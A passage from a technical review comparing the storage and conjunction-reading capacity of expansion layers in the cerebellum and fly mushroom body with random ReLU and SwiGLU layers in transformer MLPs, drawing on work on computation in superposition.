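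A weighted sum only approximates what a real Purkinje cell does, but the approximation was close in slice recordings by Brunel and colleagues, where the response to two simultaneous inputs was 95% of the sum of the separate responses. The prediction that most synapses are silent still holds if the cell applies a smooth, increasing nonlinear function to the total. But the calculation no longer applies if separate dendritic branches generate their own spikes, because the cell is then closer to a two-layer network. The cell's output may also be more complicated than a single spike. In a detailed simulation by Steuber and colleagues (2007), described in Brunel and colleagues' 2025 review, the cell responded to each pattern with a burst of spikes and then a pause, which was shorter for learned patterns.

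### Marr's estimate and later corrections

Marr had estimated that each Purkinje cell learns about 200 contexts, far fewer than 40,000. In his theory, a synapse is either strengthened or not, and strengthening is permanent. Tyrrell and Willshaw describe this as an associative net, a memory made of on-off synapses, and point out that it saturates. As learning strengthens more synapses, patterns the cell has never learned become more likely to activate mostly strengthened synapses, making the cell fire when it should not.

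The more parallel fibres each pattern activates, the sooner this happens. If each pattern activates a random fraction f of the fibres, the fraction of strengthened synapses after P patterns is 1 − (1 − f)^P. If learning has to stop when half of 200,000 synapses have strengthened, the cell can learn 277 patterns that each activate 500 fibres, but only 138 patterns at 1,000 fibres each and 27 at 5,000. This is why Marr wanted as few active granule cells as possible.

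Tyrrell and Willshaw checked Marr's estimate of 200 associations by simulating a Purkinje cell with its 200,000 granule cells and the surrounding inhibitory cells. They found that the estimate was the right order of magnitude, even though some of the assumptions behind it were wrong. The simulated circuit stored less and behaved more randomly than Marr had expected.

Albus applied Cover's result and got a much larger estimate, 200,000 associations. His calculation allows negative weights and leaves no margin for noise. Brunel and colleagues corrected both assumptions and got 40,000.

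Marr's figure of 200 and the later figure of 40,000 measure different things. Marr's cell has to recognise the contexts it has learned and ignore all other inputs, including new ones. The cell in the 2004 model only has to respond correctly to a fixed list of 40,000 patterns, and for about 25,000 of them the correct response is to stay silent. Its response to any pattern outside the list is unconstrained. The timescales also differ. Marr assumed that a mossy-fibre signal lasts many tens of milliseconds, whereas 40,000 windows of 1.8 milliseconds cover little more than a minute of movement.

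### Learning one pattern after another

A Hebbian readout can learn its patterns in any order, because each pattern adds its own term to the weights. An optimised readout usually has to return to each pattern many times. The perceptron rule is certain to find suitable weights if any exist, provided that training keeps cycling through all the patterns. Brunel and colleagues report that this remains true when the weights cannot be negative.

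Without such rehearsal, later learning disturbs earlier learning. If the readout changes its response to pattern B by an amount e, its response to an earlier pattern A changes by

e × k(A, B) / k(B, B).

Here k is the kernel, so the disturbance is proportional to the overlap between A and B in the expansion layer.

Overlap also determines how much rehearsal two similar patterns need. Suppose that A should produce +1 and B should produce −1, and that the readout trains on them alternately, each time removing the whole error on the current pattern. If the two patterns overlap by a fraction o, each correction leaves an error on the other pattern that is o times the error just corrected. A readout that learns directly from mossy fibres with an overlap of 80% needs 14 corrections before both errors are below 0.1. If it learns from granule cells that fire only when all four of their inputs are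 active, the overlap is 41% and 4 corrections are enough.

When the readout learns many unrelated patterns after A, the resulting changes in its response to A have random signs and partly cancel. If the readout subtracts the average activity, each pattern's overlap with A has a typical size of 1/√dim, so n later corrections of size 1 change the response to A by about √(n/dim). In the model fly, reducing the coding level from 50% to 5% raises the dimension from 120 to 620. The readout can then learn about five times as many later patterns before its response to A changes by the same amount.

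An animal that learns a new skill does not practise all its old ones again, so a real Purkinje cell may store fewer lasting associations than the optimum allows. Miles and Lisberger proposed that learning begins at the Purkinje cell's synapses and later moves to the deep cerebellar nuclei, which receive the Purkinje cells' output. If so, the Purkinje cell would not have to hold every association permanently.

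Reaching the optimum also requires a teaching signal that sets the direction of change in each cell. In their 2025 review, Brunel and colleagues describe one possible solution, which Bouvier and colleagues proposed in 2018. A climbing fibre fires at random and slightly alters the movement. If this makes the movement worse, the fibre fires again and the active synapses weaken, but they strengthen if it doesn't fire again. Experiments in slices fit this rule, but nobody has yet shown that an animal uses it to learn a movement.

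### Patterns and labels with structure

All of these capacities are for patterns that are independent of one another. During a real movement, the input usually changes gradually and so does the correct output. Clopath, Nadal and Brunel (2012), in *Storage of Correlated Patterns in Standard and Bistable Purkinje Cell Models*, found that the number of associations a cell can store rises with the correlation between successive inputs and between successive outputs. The number grows without limit as both correlations approach 1, where the cell is storing the same association repeatedly. A higher count does not mean that the cell holds more information, since each correct output is partly predictable from the last. Correlation did not change the distribution of weights at capacity, so the finding of many silent synapses also holds for correlated patterns.

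Purkinje cells vary their firing rate instead of only switching on and off. Clopath and Brunel (2013), in *Optimal Properties of Analog Perceptrons with Excitatory Weights*, repeated the analysis with graded inputs and outputs. A large fraction of synapses was again silent at capacity, and the best input was sparse and nearly all-or-nothing, even though the model allowed graded activity.

Random labels are a hard test because any overlap between patterns is a source of error. If similar patterns usually have the same label, as in smooth motor tasks, many of the interference terms in the Hebbian sum have the correct sign and help the readout.

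The calculations also assume that the input weights are fixed, so each pattern always produces the same expansion-layer activity apart from noise. If training changes the input weights too, it can move patterns with different labels further apart, and Cover's count for the readout weights no longer limits what the whole network can store. But learning B may then change the expansion-layer activity for A as well as the readout weights, so the overlap formula accounts for only part of the forgetting in an artificial network that learns one task after another.

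## Reading pairwise ANDs from a random ReLU layer

The capacity of a Purkinje cell is the number of patterns it can learn. An expansion layer can also be measured by the conjunctions that can be read from it. If the AND of inputs 12 and 340 is readable, the readout should be correct for every combination of active inputs, including those the network has not received before. Interference between active features, rather than the number of stored patterns, then sets the limit.

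### What counts as readable

A feature is linearly readable with error ε if a linear readout stays within ε of the feature's true value (0 or 1) on every allowed input. Hänni and colleagues' version of the universal AND task allows at most s of N features to be active at once and requires one layer of M neurons to make all N(N − 1)/2 pairwise ANDs linearly readable with error ε.

To justify this standard over linear separability alone, Hänni and colleagues state that two features can be linearly separable even though no ReLU layer makes their AND linearly separable. This seems to be wrong for their example, in which one feature is true when x1 is positive and the other when x2 is positive. The smaller of x1 and x2 is positive exactly when both are, and a readout can compute it from three neurons as ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2). There is still reason to use ε, because this readout's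 margin can also be arbitrarily thin.

### Sampling features at random

In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron samples each feature independently with probability p. It has a weight of 1 on the features it samples, a weight of 0 on all others, and a bias of −1. Its output is therefore the number of active features in its sample minus one, or zero if none is active. The readout for the AND of features 1 and 2 averages the outputs of the neurons that sample both.

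Take M = 1,000 neurons and p = 0.1. A neuron samples both features with probability 0.01, so about 10 neurons do. With three features active in total, their average output depends on which three:

| Active features | Average output of neurons that sample features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and one other | 1.1 |
| 1 and two others | 0.2 |
| Three others | 0.03 |

In the first row, features 1 and 2 contribute 2 − 1 = 1, and the third active feature adds 1 in a tenth of the neurons. In the second row, feature 1 cancels the bias, and each of the other two features adds 0.1 on average. In the last row, a neuron responds only if it happens to sample at least two of the three active features.

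A threshold of 0.5 easily separates these averages, but 10 neurons are too few for every pair to stay close to its average. When one member of a pair is active, the two other active features have 20 possible connections to the pair's 10 neurons, and five connections are enough to raise the readout to 0.5. This happens about 4% of the time. With N = 1,000 and three active features, 2,991 pairs have exactly one active member, so about 130 ANDs would be read as true when they are false. About 22 of the 499,500 pairs would have no neuron.

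With 20,000 neurons, about 200 sample each pair. Adding up bounds on the chance of each possible error, over every pair and every set of three active features, gives a chance of at most about 0.1% that the layer misreads anything. The layer supplies 25 times as many ANDs as it has neurons. By the same bound, 10,000 features would need about 25,500 neurons and a million features about 36,500. The required width grows slowly because the number of possible errors rises only as a power of N, while the chance of each one falls exponentially with the number of neurons that sample the pair.

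Additional active features require far more neurons. The 0.2 in the table is (s − 1)p, which averaging over more neurons does not reduce. Reducing it requires a smaller p, but each pair is covered by Mp² neurons, so halving p means quadrupling M to keep the same coverage. With ten active features and a p of 0.025, which is close to the best choice, the same bound gives about 930,000 neurons for 1,000 features, more than one per pair. For 10,000 features it gives about 1.3 million, still far fewer than the 50 million pairs.

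### The same count in the fly and the rat

If every expansion cell samples exactly K of N inputs at random, the expected number of cells that sample a given pair is

M × K(K − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

With seven inputs per cell, this gives 34 Kenyon cells per pair for the fly, or about 24 using the 58 glomeruli and 1,917 Kenyon cells that Schlegel and colleagues counted in one hemisphere. For the rat, it gives 0.05 granule cells per pair, consistent with the 5% of mossy-fibre pairs that share a granule cell upstream of a given Purkinje cell.

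The rat's circuit can also rarely average over several cells, because only about 0.13% of mossy-fibre pairs share two or more of these granule cells. Nearly every pair that shares a cell shares only one. Suppose a granule cell fires when at least two of its four inputs are active, and 300 of the 7,000 mossy fibres are active. If only one member of the pair is active, the cell's other two inputs make it fire anyway about 8% of the time, and there is no second cell to average with. Supplying ten cells for every pair would take about 41 million granule cells instead of 209,000.

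The fly has enough Kenyon cells, but an odour can activate too many of its inputs. Suppose 10 of the 50 channels are active and Kenyon cells follow the same rule, with a bias of −1. The cells that sample a given pair then have an average output of 1.83 when both members are active, 0.94 when one is and 0.33 when neither is. Even after the best rescaling, the readout is off by 0.20. A weighted sum of the two inputs, without Kenyon cells, is off by 0.25, so the expansion hardly helps.

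Real Kenyon cells have a higher threshold, which suits them to conjunctions of more than two inputs, and an output neuron could combine their activity in a better way than averaging. But the example shows that good coverage of pairs is not enough to read pairwise ANDs if many inputs are active together.

### Growth of the width with the number of features

Hänni and colleagues prove that when each feature has its own input line, the width needs to grow only polylogarithmically, as a power of log N. For a fixed s and large N, some layer with width M of about log⁸N/ε² makes every pairwise AND readable within ε on all inputs with at most s active features. In their proof, each neuron samples each feature with probability p = log²N/√M. About log⁴N neurons then sample any given pair, but only about log⁶N/√M of them also sample a given third feature. Errors come from the neurons that sample a third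 active feature, and their share of the pair's neurons approaches zero as the layer widens.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the eighth power of log₂N is about 25 billion for a million features, so the theorem gives no practical estimate of width. Much of this size seems to come from loose bounds in the proof. The figure of 36,500 neurons for a million features uses the same construction, although it allows at most three active features and requires only that the readout fall on the correct side of 0.5.

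The AND of more than two features needs a lower bias, −(n − 1) for n features, and denser sampling, so that every set of n features still has neurons in common. For 200 of 20,000 neurons to sample each triple, p would have to be about 0.22, instead of the 0.1 needed for pairs, which also increases interference. Any Boolean function of a few features, such as XOR, is a weighted sum of the features and their ANDs, so a layer that supplies the ANDs also supplies these functions.

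### Inputs that are already in superposition

Inside a network, features seldom have separate input coordinates. Suppose instead that the input is a vector of width D that holds N features in superposition, each with its own direction, nearly orthogonal to the others. The dot product of this vector with a feature's direction approximately recovers the feature, and the neurons can sample the recovered values as before. Both steps are linear, so one matrix can perform them together, with each neuron's weight vector equal to the sum of the directions of the features it samples.

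With s active features, cross-talk gives each recovered value an error of about √(s/D). A neuron that samples pN features adds up pN of these errors, most of them from absent features. Because the errors are random, their sum is about √(pNs/D). If the hidden layer is also D neurons wide, p cannot fall much below 1/√D, or some pairs of features will share no neurons. The noise therefore stays small only if D is at least about N^(2/3).

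Constant factors make this limit tighter in practice. With D = 10,000, N = 100,000, three active features and p = 0.03, only about nine neurons sample each pair. Each neuron still samples 3,000 features, and its noise is about 0.95, as large as the signal.

The abstract of Hänni and colleagues gives a width of N^(2/3) for this one-layer task, up to powers of log N, which agrees with the argument above. Their theorem in the body of the paper gives a smaller width, about √N/ε², for fixed s and a suitably chosen set of feature directions. The simple noise calculation supports only the larger width. Their next result, which uses a different readout, implies that a width below √N is enough for the task.

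### Dense random weights

In this result, every neuron receives every feature, with weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution and no bias. An untrained MLP layer has this form if its weights are initialized from a Gaussian and its biases are set to zero. For separate inputs, a width of about 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, again makes all pairwise ANDs readable.

The readout for features 1 and 2 adds the activity of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the activity of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and only features 1 and 2 are active. Half of the same-sign neurons have two positive weights and respond strongly, while the other half are inactive, so the average activity across the whole group is 0.80. In the opposite-sign neurons, the weights partly cancel, and the average is 0.33. If only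 feature 1 is active, the sign of the second weight makes no difference, so both groups average 0.40 and the difference is zero.

With 1,000 neurons, and the readout scaled so that a true AND gives 1, random variation causes an error with a standard deviation of about 0.13. As the number of active features s grows, the difference between the groups shrinks roughly as 1/√s and the noise grows as √s, so the error is proportional to s/√M, where M is the number of neurons. The correct scaling also depends on s. To handle a varying s, Hänni and colleagues first pass the input through extra layers that equalise its length, which increases the depth from one layer to three.

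The dense layer also works on inputs in superposition. If N is at most a fixed power of D, and exactly s features are active, the error is about 1/√D up to logarithmic factors. A width of N^(2/3) is no longer necessary because the readout uses each neuron's actual response to each feature's direction. In the sampling construction, most of that response counts as noise because it comes from overlaps with features the neuron doesn't sample.

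This result fits an MLP much better than it fits the brain circuits, where the inputs to the expansion layer are excitatory and so have no differing signs to sort by. It also means that a probe may find a conjunction in a layer that never learned to compute it. The result doesn't show which solution training reaches, but *Compressed Computation* studies that question on the same task.

### Error correction between layers

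A network that computes in several steps has to use approximately correct ANDs as inputs to further ANDs. Some error is unavoidable if the readout is linear. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, derive the minimum. If each readout gives 1 for its own feature, the typical cross-talk from another feature, as a root mean square, is at least

√[(N − D) / (D(N − 1))].

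For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, this is 0.095. Each layer of ANDs can amplify the errors in its input, so the errors may grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Hänni and colleagues therefore insert an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs. This layer adds each feature's approximate value, with random signs, to a random set of about √(D/s) neurons. A staircase function built from ReLUs then rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. If the accumulated error in a neuron is below one third, rounding removes it. The remaining errors come from neurons that receive three or more active features, and they leave each feature with an error of only about √(s/D), up to logarithmic factors.

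Each neuron in the correction layer receives contributions from about N/√(sD) features, nearly all of them absent, and their errors add up before rounding. If each error is about √(s/D), the sum stays below one third only while N is less than about D^(3/2), ignoring factors of s. The width D must therefore exceed about N^(2/3), the same power as before. By alternating AND layers with correction layers, a network of width about N^(2/3)s² can compute a Boolean circuit that is N features wide and L steps deep, using 2L layers. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep at most s features active at every step. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for this theorem as a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so it is less secure than the one-layer results.

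The condition on activity rules out applying the universal AND at layer after layer. With 20 active features, 190 pairwise ANDs are true. If the next layer used all of those as features, 17,955 of their pairwise ANDs would be true. A deep circuit therefore has to pass on only a small selection of conjunctions at each step.

Some evidence suggests that language models correct errors in this way. Heimersheim and Mendel moved the activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model, a small distance and found that its output hardly changed. A correction layer would have this effect, but Hänni and colleagues, who cite the experiments, call the evidence weak. Borobia and colleagues cite later perturbation experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that point to error correction for specific features.

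### Lower bounds, and why they permit such narrow layers

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, ICLR 2026) proves that computing G pairwise ANDs takes at least on the order of √(G log G) neurons, which seems to contradict these results. A million features form 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, for which this expression is about 3.7 million, while the random construction needed 36,500 neurons.

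The proof works by counting tasks. A task is an ordered list of G pairs, and the network has to output their ANDs in that order. One architecture must perform every such task by changing only its parameters, so different tasks need different parameter settings. With 1,000 features and lists of 1,000 pairs, there are about 2^18,930 possible lists, so most of them require about 18,930 bits of parameters. At 8 bits per weight, that is about 2,370 weights, or one 49 by 49 matrix. In general, the number of bits grows as G log G. Since a layer of width D has about D² weights, D has to grow as √(G log G) if the number of layers and the bits per weight stay fixed.

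Adler and Shavit select a large set of tasks that differ from one another on many inputs, like the codewords of an error-correcting code. Even a network that is allowed a limited share of wrong answers therefore needs different parameters for each of these tasks. Shi and colleagues caution that the share of errors is measured on inputs that activate exactly one of the listed pairs, not on all inputs with two active features. A network that always answered "false" would be right on most inputs with two active features.

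Universal AND is a single task that always uses the same complete set of pairs, so this count gives no lower bound on the weights of the hidden layer. The readouts specify which AND is which. For 1,000 features and 20,000 neurons, there are 20 million input weights, while a full set of readouts would have 499,500 × 20,000 entries, or about 10 billion, most of them zero. Hänni and colleagues leave the readouts out of the width because they require only that any later neuron or probe be able to read each AND. Adler and Shavit require the network to compute its chosen outputs and write them into a vector that the next layer can use, so their total includes the weights that do this.

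A difference in exactness would not explain the gap. Adler and Shavit's network gives exact answers, while the readouts of Hänni and colleagues are approximate. But Shi and colleagues note that thresholding makes any readout with an error below 1/2 exact too.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* also describes a network that nearly reaches the bound. It uses on the order of √G log G neurons and a constant number of layers, and makes no errors when at most two features are active. Allowing s active features multiplies the width by a factor on the order of s·2^s·log N, which makes the design impractical unless s is small.

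Adler and Shavit's main technique reverses the sampling construction. Hänni and colleagues give each feature a random set of neurons and read the AND of two features from the neurons their sets share. Adler and Shavit give each output AND its own random set and route both of its inputs there. This is efficient when each feature takes part in few ANDs. For features in more than about G^(1/4) ANDs, the network uses shared random codes for the inputs instead.

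A layer of width D can use such designs to compute a chosen list of nearly D² ANDs, compared with about D^(3/2) features per step in the circuits of Hänni and colleagues. Borobia and colleagues attribute the difference to what passes between stages. Approximate values always carry some cross-talk, whereas a threshold after each stage can restore exact zeros and ones. A layer can represent far more features than it can compute. When few features are active at once, D dimensions can hold exponentially many in superposition, because storing a feature doesn't require weights that specify what to compute from it.

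### Exact thresholds for one layer of gates

The results so far describe how widths grow but don't give the constants. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the constants for a simpler arrangement. Each of N features has a random Gaussian direction in a vector of width D, and s randomly chosen features are active. Every pair has its own threshold unit, which takes the dot product of the vector with the sum of the pair's two directions and fires if the result exceeds a bias. D is therefore the width of the stored vector, and N(N − 1)/2 neurons read it.

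Without interference, the result would be the number of active members in the pair (0, 1 or 2). Each member also contributes an error of about √(s/D). A natural bias is 1.5, halfway between 1 and 2, which leaves a margin of 0.5. The pairs most likely to fail are the roughly sN pairs with one active member. Suppose for now that log s is negligible next to log N. Each pair's error is the sum of its two members' errors, so if the errors of these pairs were independent, the largest would be about 2√(s log N / D). Setting this equal to 0.5 gives D = 16s log N, and above this width the expected number of wrong outputs approaches zero.

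Pairs that share a feature also share that feature's error, so the errors of different pairs are not all independent. The largest total error is therefore the largest error among the N inactive features plus the largest among the s active ones. When s is small, the second term is minor and the total is only about √(2s log N / D). Setting this equal to 0.5 gives D = 8s log N. Above this width, all outputs are correct with probability approaching 1.

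Raising the bias from 1.5 to almost 2 reduces both widths by a factor of four. Only about s²/2 pairs have both members active, so their largest error is small and they need little margin. Nearly the whole distance between 1 and 2 can therefore go to the more numerous pairs with one active member. This doubles their margin, and D depends on the square of the margin.

| Requirement | Bias of 1.5 | Best bias |
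|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors approaches 0 | 16s log N | 4s log N |
| Probability of no errors approaches 1 | 8s log N | 2s log N |

These constants hold only when s is extremely small compared with N. When N = s⁴, for example with 20 active features out of 160,000, the leading-order formulas give 20 and 13.3 for the upper row and 18 and 12.5 for the lower row, so the choice of bias and criterion changes the width by less than a factor of two. When log s and log N are nearly equal, all four thresholds become 32s log s.

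The gap between the rows comes from rare events in which many gates fail together. If one active feature gives an unusually strong signal, many pairs that contain it can cross the threshold at once. Li and colleagues simulated an extreme case with s = 1,024 and N = s⁶⁴, using a bias of 1.5 and a vector 1.5 times the width at which outputs typically become reliable. All 4,096 random draws were free of errors, yet the expected number of wrong outputs was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The lower row is the relevant one for a network that has to work on nearly every input.

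The bias has a large effect even at less extreme sizes. With N = s⁴ and a vector 35% wider than the threshold for the best bias, a tuned bias gave entirely correct outputs in 3,984 of 4,096 draws, compared with 2 for a bias of 1.5.

When N = s⁴, computing the ANDs directly needs a vector of width 12.5s log N, while recovering each feature with its own threshold unit needs only 4.5s log N. The ANDs need more width because the bias for an AND has to lie below the sum of the two weakest active features and above the sum of the strongest active feature and the strongest inactive one. The bias for a single feature only has to separate active features from inactive ones. A network with enough neurons could therefore use a much narrower vector by recovering the features first and combining them in a second layer.

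These thresholds all assume that the active features are chosen without regard to their directions. If someone could pick the worst set of s features after seeing the directions, the interference would add up instead of partly cancelling, and the width would have to grow as s² log N. Features in a trained network may not be random or independent. If features that often occur together also have similar directions, the network could need a width well above the values in the table.

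## Checking the theory's assumptions against transformer MLP layers

The widths needed to read ANDs depend on how the features are arranged, and the storage limits depend on sparse activity and fixed input weights. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, meets few of these conditions exactly. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with MLP layers, which process each token separately. Each MLP layer receives a vector of width D and passes it through M hidden neurons.

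### A smaller expansion

*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) lists the layer widths of 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models' MLP layers have between 2.7 and 6 hidden neurons per input dimension (exactly 4 in four of the models), far below the ratios of 40 in the fly and about 30 in the rat.

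How much the smaller expansion reduces the dimension of the layer's activity depends on the coding level. Suppose the input varies equally in all D directions and the input weights are random and Gaussian. If half of the ReLU neurons are active at a time, the dimension is about 1.3D with 4 neurons per input and 1.8D with 40. If a higher threshold leaves only 5% active, it is about 3.6D with 4 neurons per input and 19D with 40. Sparse activity still raises the dimension of a transformer-sized layer, but the layer loses most of the gain seen in the brain circuits because the dimension cannot exceed the number of neurons.

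The ratio M/D also overstates the expansion if the input holds features in superposition. Gemma 3 27B has D = 5,376 and M = 21,504. If its input vector held 100,000 features, the layer would have only about one hidden neuron for every five features, the reverse of what Marr and Albus described. The universal AND results would still hold, since they allow far fewer neurons than features.

### Dense inputs and gated neurons

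Although each MLP neuron has a weight for every input coordinate, many coordinates matter little on any one token. Szatkowski and colleagues could set the smallest 51% of Gemma 3 27B's MLP inputs to zero and keep at least 99% of the model's accuracy. That still leaves about 2,600 inputs per neuron, compared with four to seven in the brain circuits. The optima calculated for fixed excitatory synapses don't apply to these MLP layers.

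Most current models also use a different kind of neuron. In the most widely adopted design, SwiGLU, each neuron has two weight vectors, u and g, and *Prox* (2026) gives its output as

h = (u·x) × SiLU(g·x).

The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. A gated neuron with output SiLU(g · x)(u · x) can compute an AND without a bias. If u reads only feature 1 and g reads only feature 2, the output is 0.73 when both features are on and exactly 0 otherwise.

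A random SwiGLU layer also makes every pairwise AND readable. Suppose each neuron computes (u·x)SiLU(g·x), where the weights in u and g are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A readout can read the AND of features 1 and 2 by giving each neuron the weight u1g2 + u2g1 and averaging over the layer. The average of u1(u·x) is x1, because the other weights are independent of u1. The average of g2·SiLU(g·x) is x2/2, because SiLU(z) is z/2 plus an even function, and the even part averages to zero when multiplied by g2. Each of the two products in the readout weight therefore contributes x1x2/2, so the expected reading is exactly x1x2.

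The gated layer's random error is about s/√M, as in the dense ReLU layer, where s is the number of active features and M is the number of neurons. With ten active features and the 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 0.1. Unlike the ReLU readout, the gated readout doesn't need a different scale for each number of active features. This advantage is smaller in practice because transformers usually rescale the input vector to a fixed length before the MLP layer, so each feature's value shrinks as more features become active.

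### How sparse the hidden activity is

Coding level is easy to define for neurons that are either silent or active, but SwiGLU neurons almost never output exactly zero. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports activity in a model with both SwiGLU neurons and neurons that square the output of a ReLU. About 86% of the squared-ReLU outputs were zero, compared with practically none of the SwiGLU outputs.

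Counting zeros can also make a code look sparser than it is. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), switching a model from SiLU to ReLU during fine-tuning produced 80% zeros, but many came from dead neurons, which have input weights close to zero and contribute nothing. If 80% of a layer's activations were zero and half of its neurons were dead, the other half would be active 40% of the time.

Szatkowski and colleagues measured how many of a model's hidden activations they could set to zero with little loss of accuracy. For each token, they kept the largest activations, enough to make up a chosen share of the total magnitude, and set the rest to zero. They then found the largest fraction they could remove while keeping at least 99% of the model's average accuracy on nine language tasks.

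| Model before instruction tuning | Input width D | Hidden neurons M | M/D | Removable hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 6,912 | 6.0 | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 21,504 | 4.0 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 14,336 | 3.5 | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5,120 | 13,824 | 2.7 | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 5,120 | 27,648 | 5.4 | 66% |

By this standard, the 13 models have coding levels between 26% and 56%, compared with 5 to 10% for Kenyon cells. Larger models generally tolerated more removal, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B tolerated 84%. Szatkowski and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound on sparsity because they applied one simple rule to every layer. The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters, so today's leading models may well be sparser.

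The pruning results in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* look similar. Removing the smallest half of the SwiGLU activations raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) only from 2.637 to 2.640, while removing 80% raised it to 2.706. Neither test rules out a use for the small activations, which together might carry a rare conjunction that hardly affects average accuracy or loss.

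Gating also weakens the link between sparseness and overlap. Fly and cerebellar activity is never negative, so two unrelated patterns overlap by a fraction f. SwiGLU outputs can be positive or negative, so their products can cancel even if every neuron is active. The table compares the cosine similarity of two inputs before and after a wide random layer. The SwiGLU values assume that the gate input, g·x, has a standard deviation of 1.

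| Similarity of the inputs | ReLU layer, no bias | SwiGLU layer | Granule cells with a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

A random SwiGLU layer therefore separates patterns about as well as granule cells that fire when two of their inputs are active in a sparse pattern. The separation of overlapping patterns that Marr described also occurs in a dense code, although training may strengthen or weaken it.

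Mixture-of-experts models come closest to the brain circuits. They replace the MLP layer with many smaller MLPs called experts, and a learned router selects a few for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Szatkowski and colleagues also tested, uses 8 of 128 experts per token. Each expert has 768 neurons, so the layer has 98,304 in total, or 48 for each of its 2,048 input dimensions. If half of the neurons in the selected experts matter, about 3% of the whole layer is active. Two tokens routed at random would share 6% of their experts on average. But the router is trained and switches neurons on in blocks, so similar tokens may share far more.

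### Inputs that overlap

Inside a transformer, features share the D input coordinates instead of each having its own input line. The derivation for the random SwiGLU layer still works if the readout replaces each single weight with the neuron's response to the feature's direction. The expected reading for a pair of features is then the product of two linear readings, one per feature, each with its own cross-talk.

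If ten features are active and their directions are random in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions, each feature reading has an error of about √(10/4,096), or 0.05. The product of two readings is then off by about 0.05 when one feature in the pair is active and about 0.0025 when neither is. Neither is active in the great majority of pairs, so multiplication suppresses most of their cross-talk, although the random error from the finite number of neurons remains.

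Related directions are harder to deal with. Suppose "mentions a dog" and "mentions a cat" have directions with a dot product of 0.3. A text that mentions only a dog then gives a dog reading of 1 and a cat reading of 0.3, so the expected reading for their AND is 0.3 instead of 0. Adding neurons reduces the random error but not this one. Either the readout has to correct for the overlap, or training has to move the directions apart. The circuit's simple count of cells per pair also no longer applies, since every neuron in the layer receives some input from every pair.

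### Three quantities called capacity

Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that people call capacity in superposition research alone. For expansion layers, it is especially important to separate the dimension of the activity, the number of patterns a readout can store, and the number of features or functions that readouts can recover.

The dimension of a layer's activity, the number of random labels one readout can memorise, and the number of ANDs that can be read from the layer can differ greatly. In the random layer of 20,000 ReLU neurons that makes every pairwise AND of 1,000 features readable when three are active, the activity has a dimension of about 6,000. By Cover's count, one readout could memorise random labels for about 40,000 inputs. Yet the layer supports 499,500 different readouts, each of which recovers one AND correctly on all 166 million possible inputs.

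The number of features that can be read from activity of a given dimension also depends on the readout. Shi and colleagues show this with two features stored in one dimension as x1 − x2, where each feature is on independently with probability p. ReLU(x1 − x2) recovers feature 1, and ReLU(x2 − x1) recovers feature 2, except when both are on and cancel. When p is 5%, these readouts explain 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains only half, however rare the features are.

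Neuroscientists have studied a related trade-off in neurons with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of several variables. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order. They measured the dimension of the neural activity by counting the ways a linear readout could learn to divide the task conditions into two groups. Nonlinear mixing made this number large. When the monkeys made errors, the dimension collapsed, and a readout could still identify the pictures but could not learn many functions of their combinations.

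*Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (Orhan and Ma, 2015) reports that some common forms of mixing also severely reduce how precisely a readout can recover each of several stimuli present together. This loss of precision was usually greater than that caused by even a large increase in noise.

An example with two neurons shows why. Suppose the neurons prefer different stimuli, and each responds to a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 75% on its preferred stimulus and 25% on the other. To recover one stimulus, a readout has to subtract the other's contribution, which adds the second neuron's noise. The noise variance is then 2.5 times what it would be without mixing. With weights of 60% and 40%, it is 13 times as large, and with equal weights the two stimuli cannot be separated at all. In a larger population, differences in how neurons mix the stimuli can reduce this added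 noise. The mixing in this example is linear, so it adds no new functions. Nonlinear mixing can add them, but it can also make the original stimuli harder to recover precisely.

Measuring one kind of capacity in a transformer therefore provides little information about the others. Szatkowski and colleagues found that effective rank, a measure related to dimension, falls relative to layer width as models grow. This does not mean that larger models have fewer readable features. Effective rank also did not predict how much activity a model could lose, since it was similar for the gate's output and the full hidden activity, although the models could lose less at the gate.

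### A readout that learns alone

Some artificial systems keep the classical division between a fixed expansion and a readout that learns. Dekoninck Bruhin and Davies (2022), in *Bioinspired random projections for robust, sparse classification*, passed music through a fixed random expansion, kept only the largest outputs, and trained a standard classifier on them to recognise genres. The expansion improved accuracy when they added noise to the data.

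Training a transformer changes the input and output weights together, so Cover's count applies only to a new readout fitted to the layer after training. Researchers have tested how this joint training affects interference between stored patterns by training networks on one task after another. In ordinary networks, learning a new task largely erases what the network learned from earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

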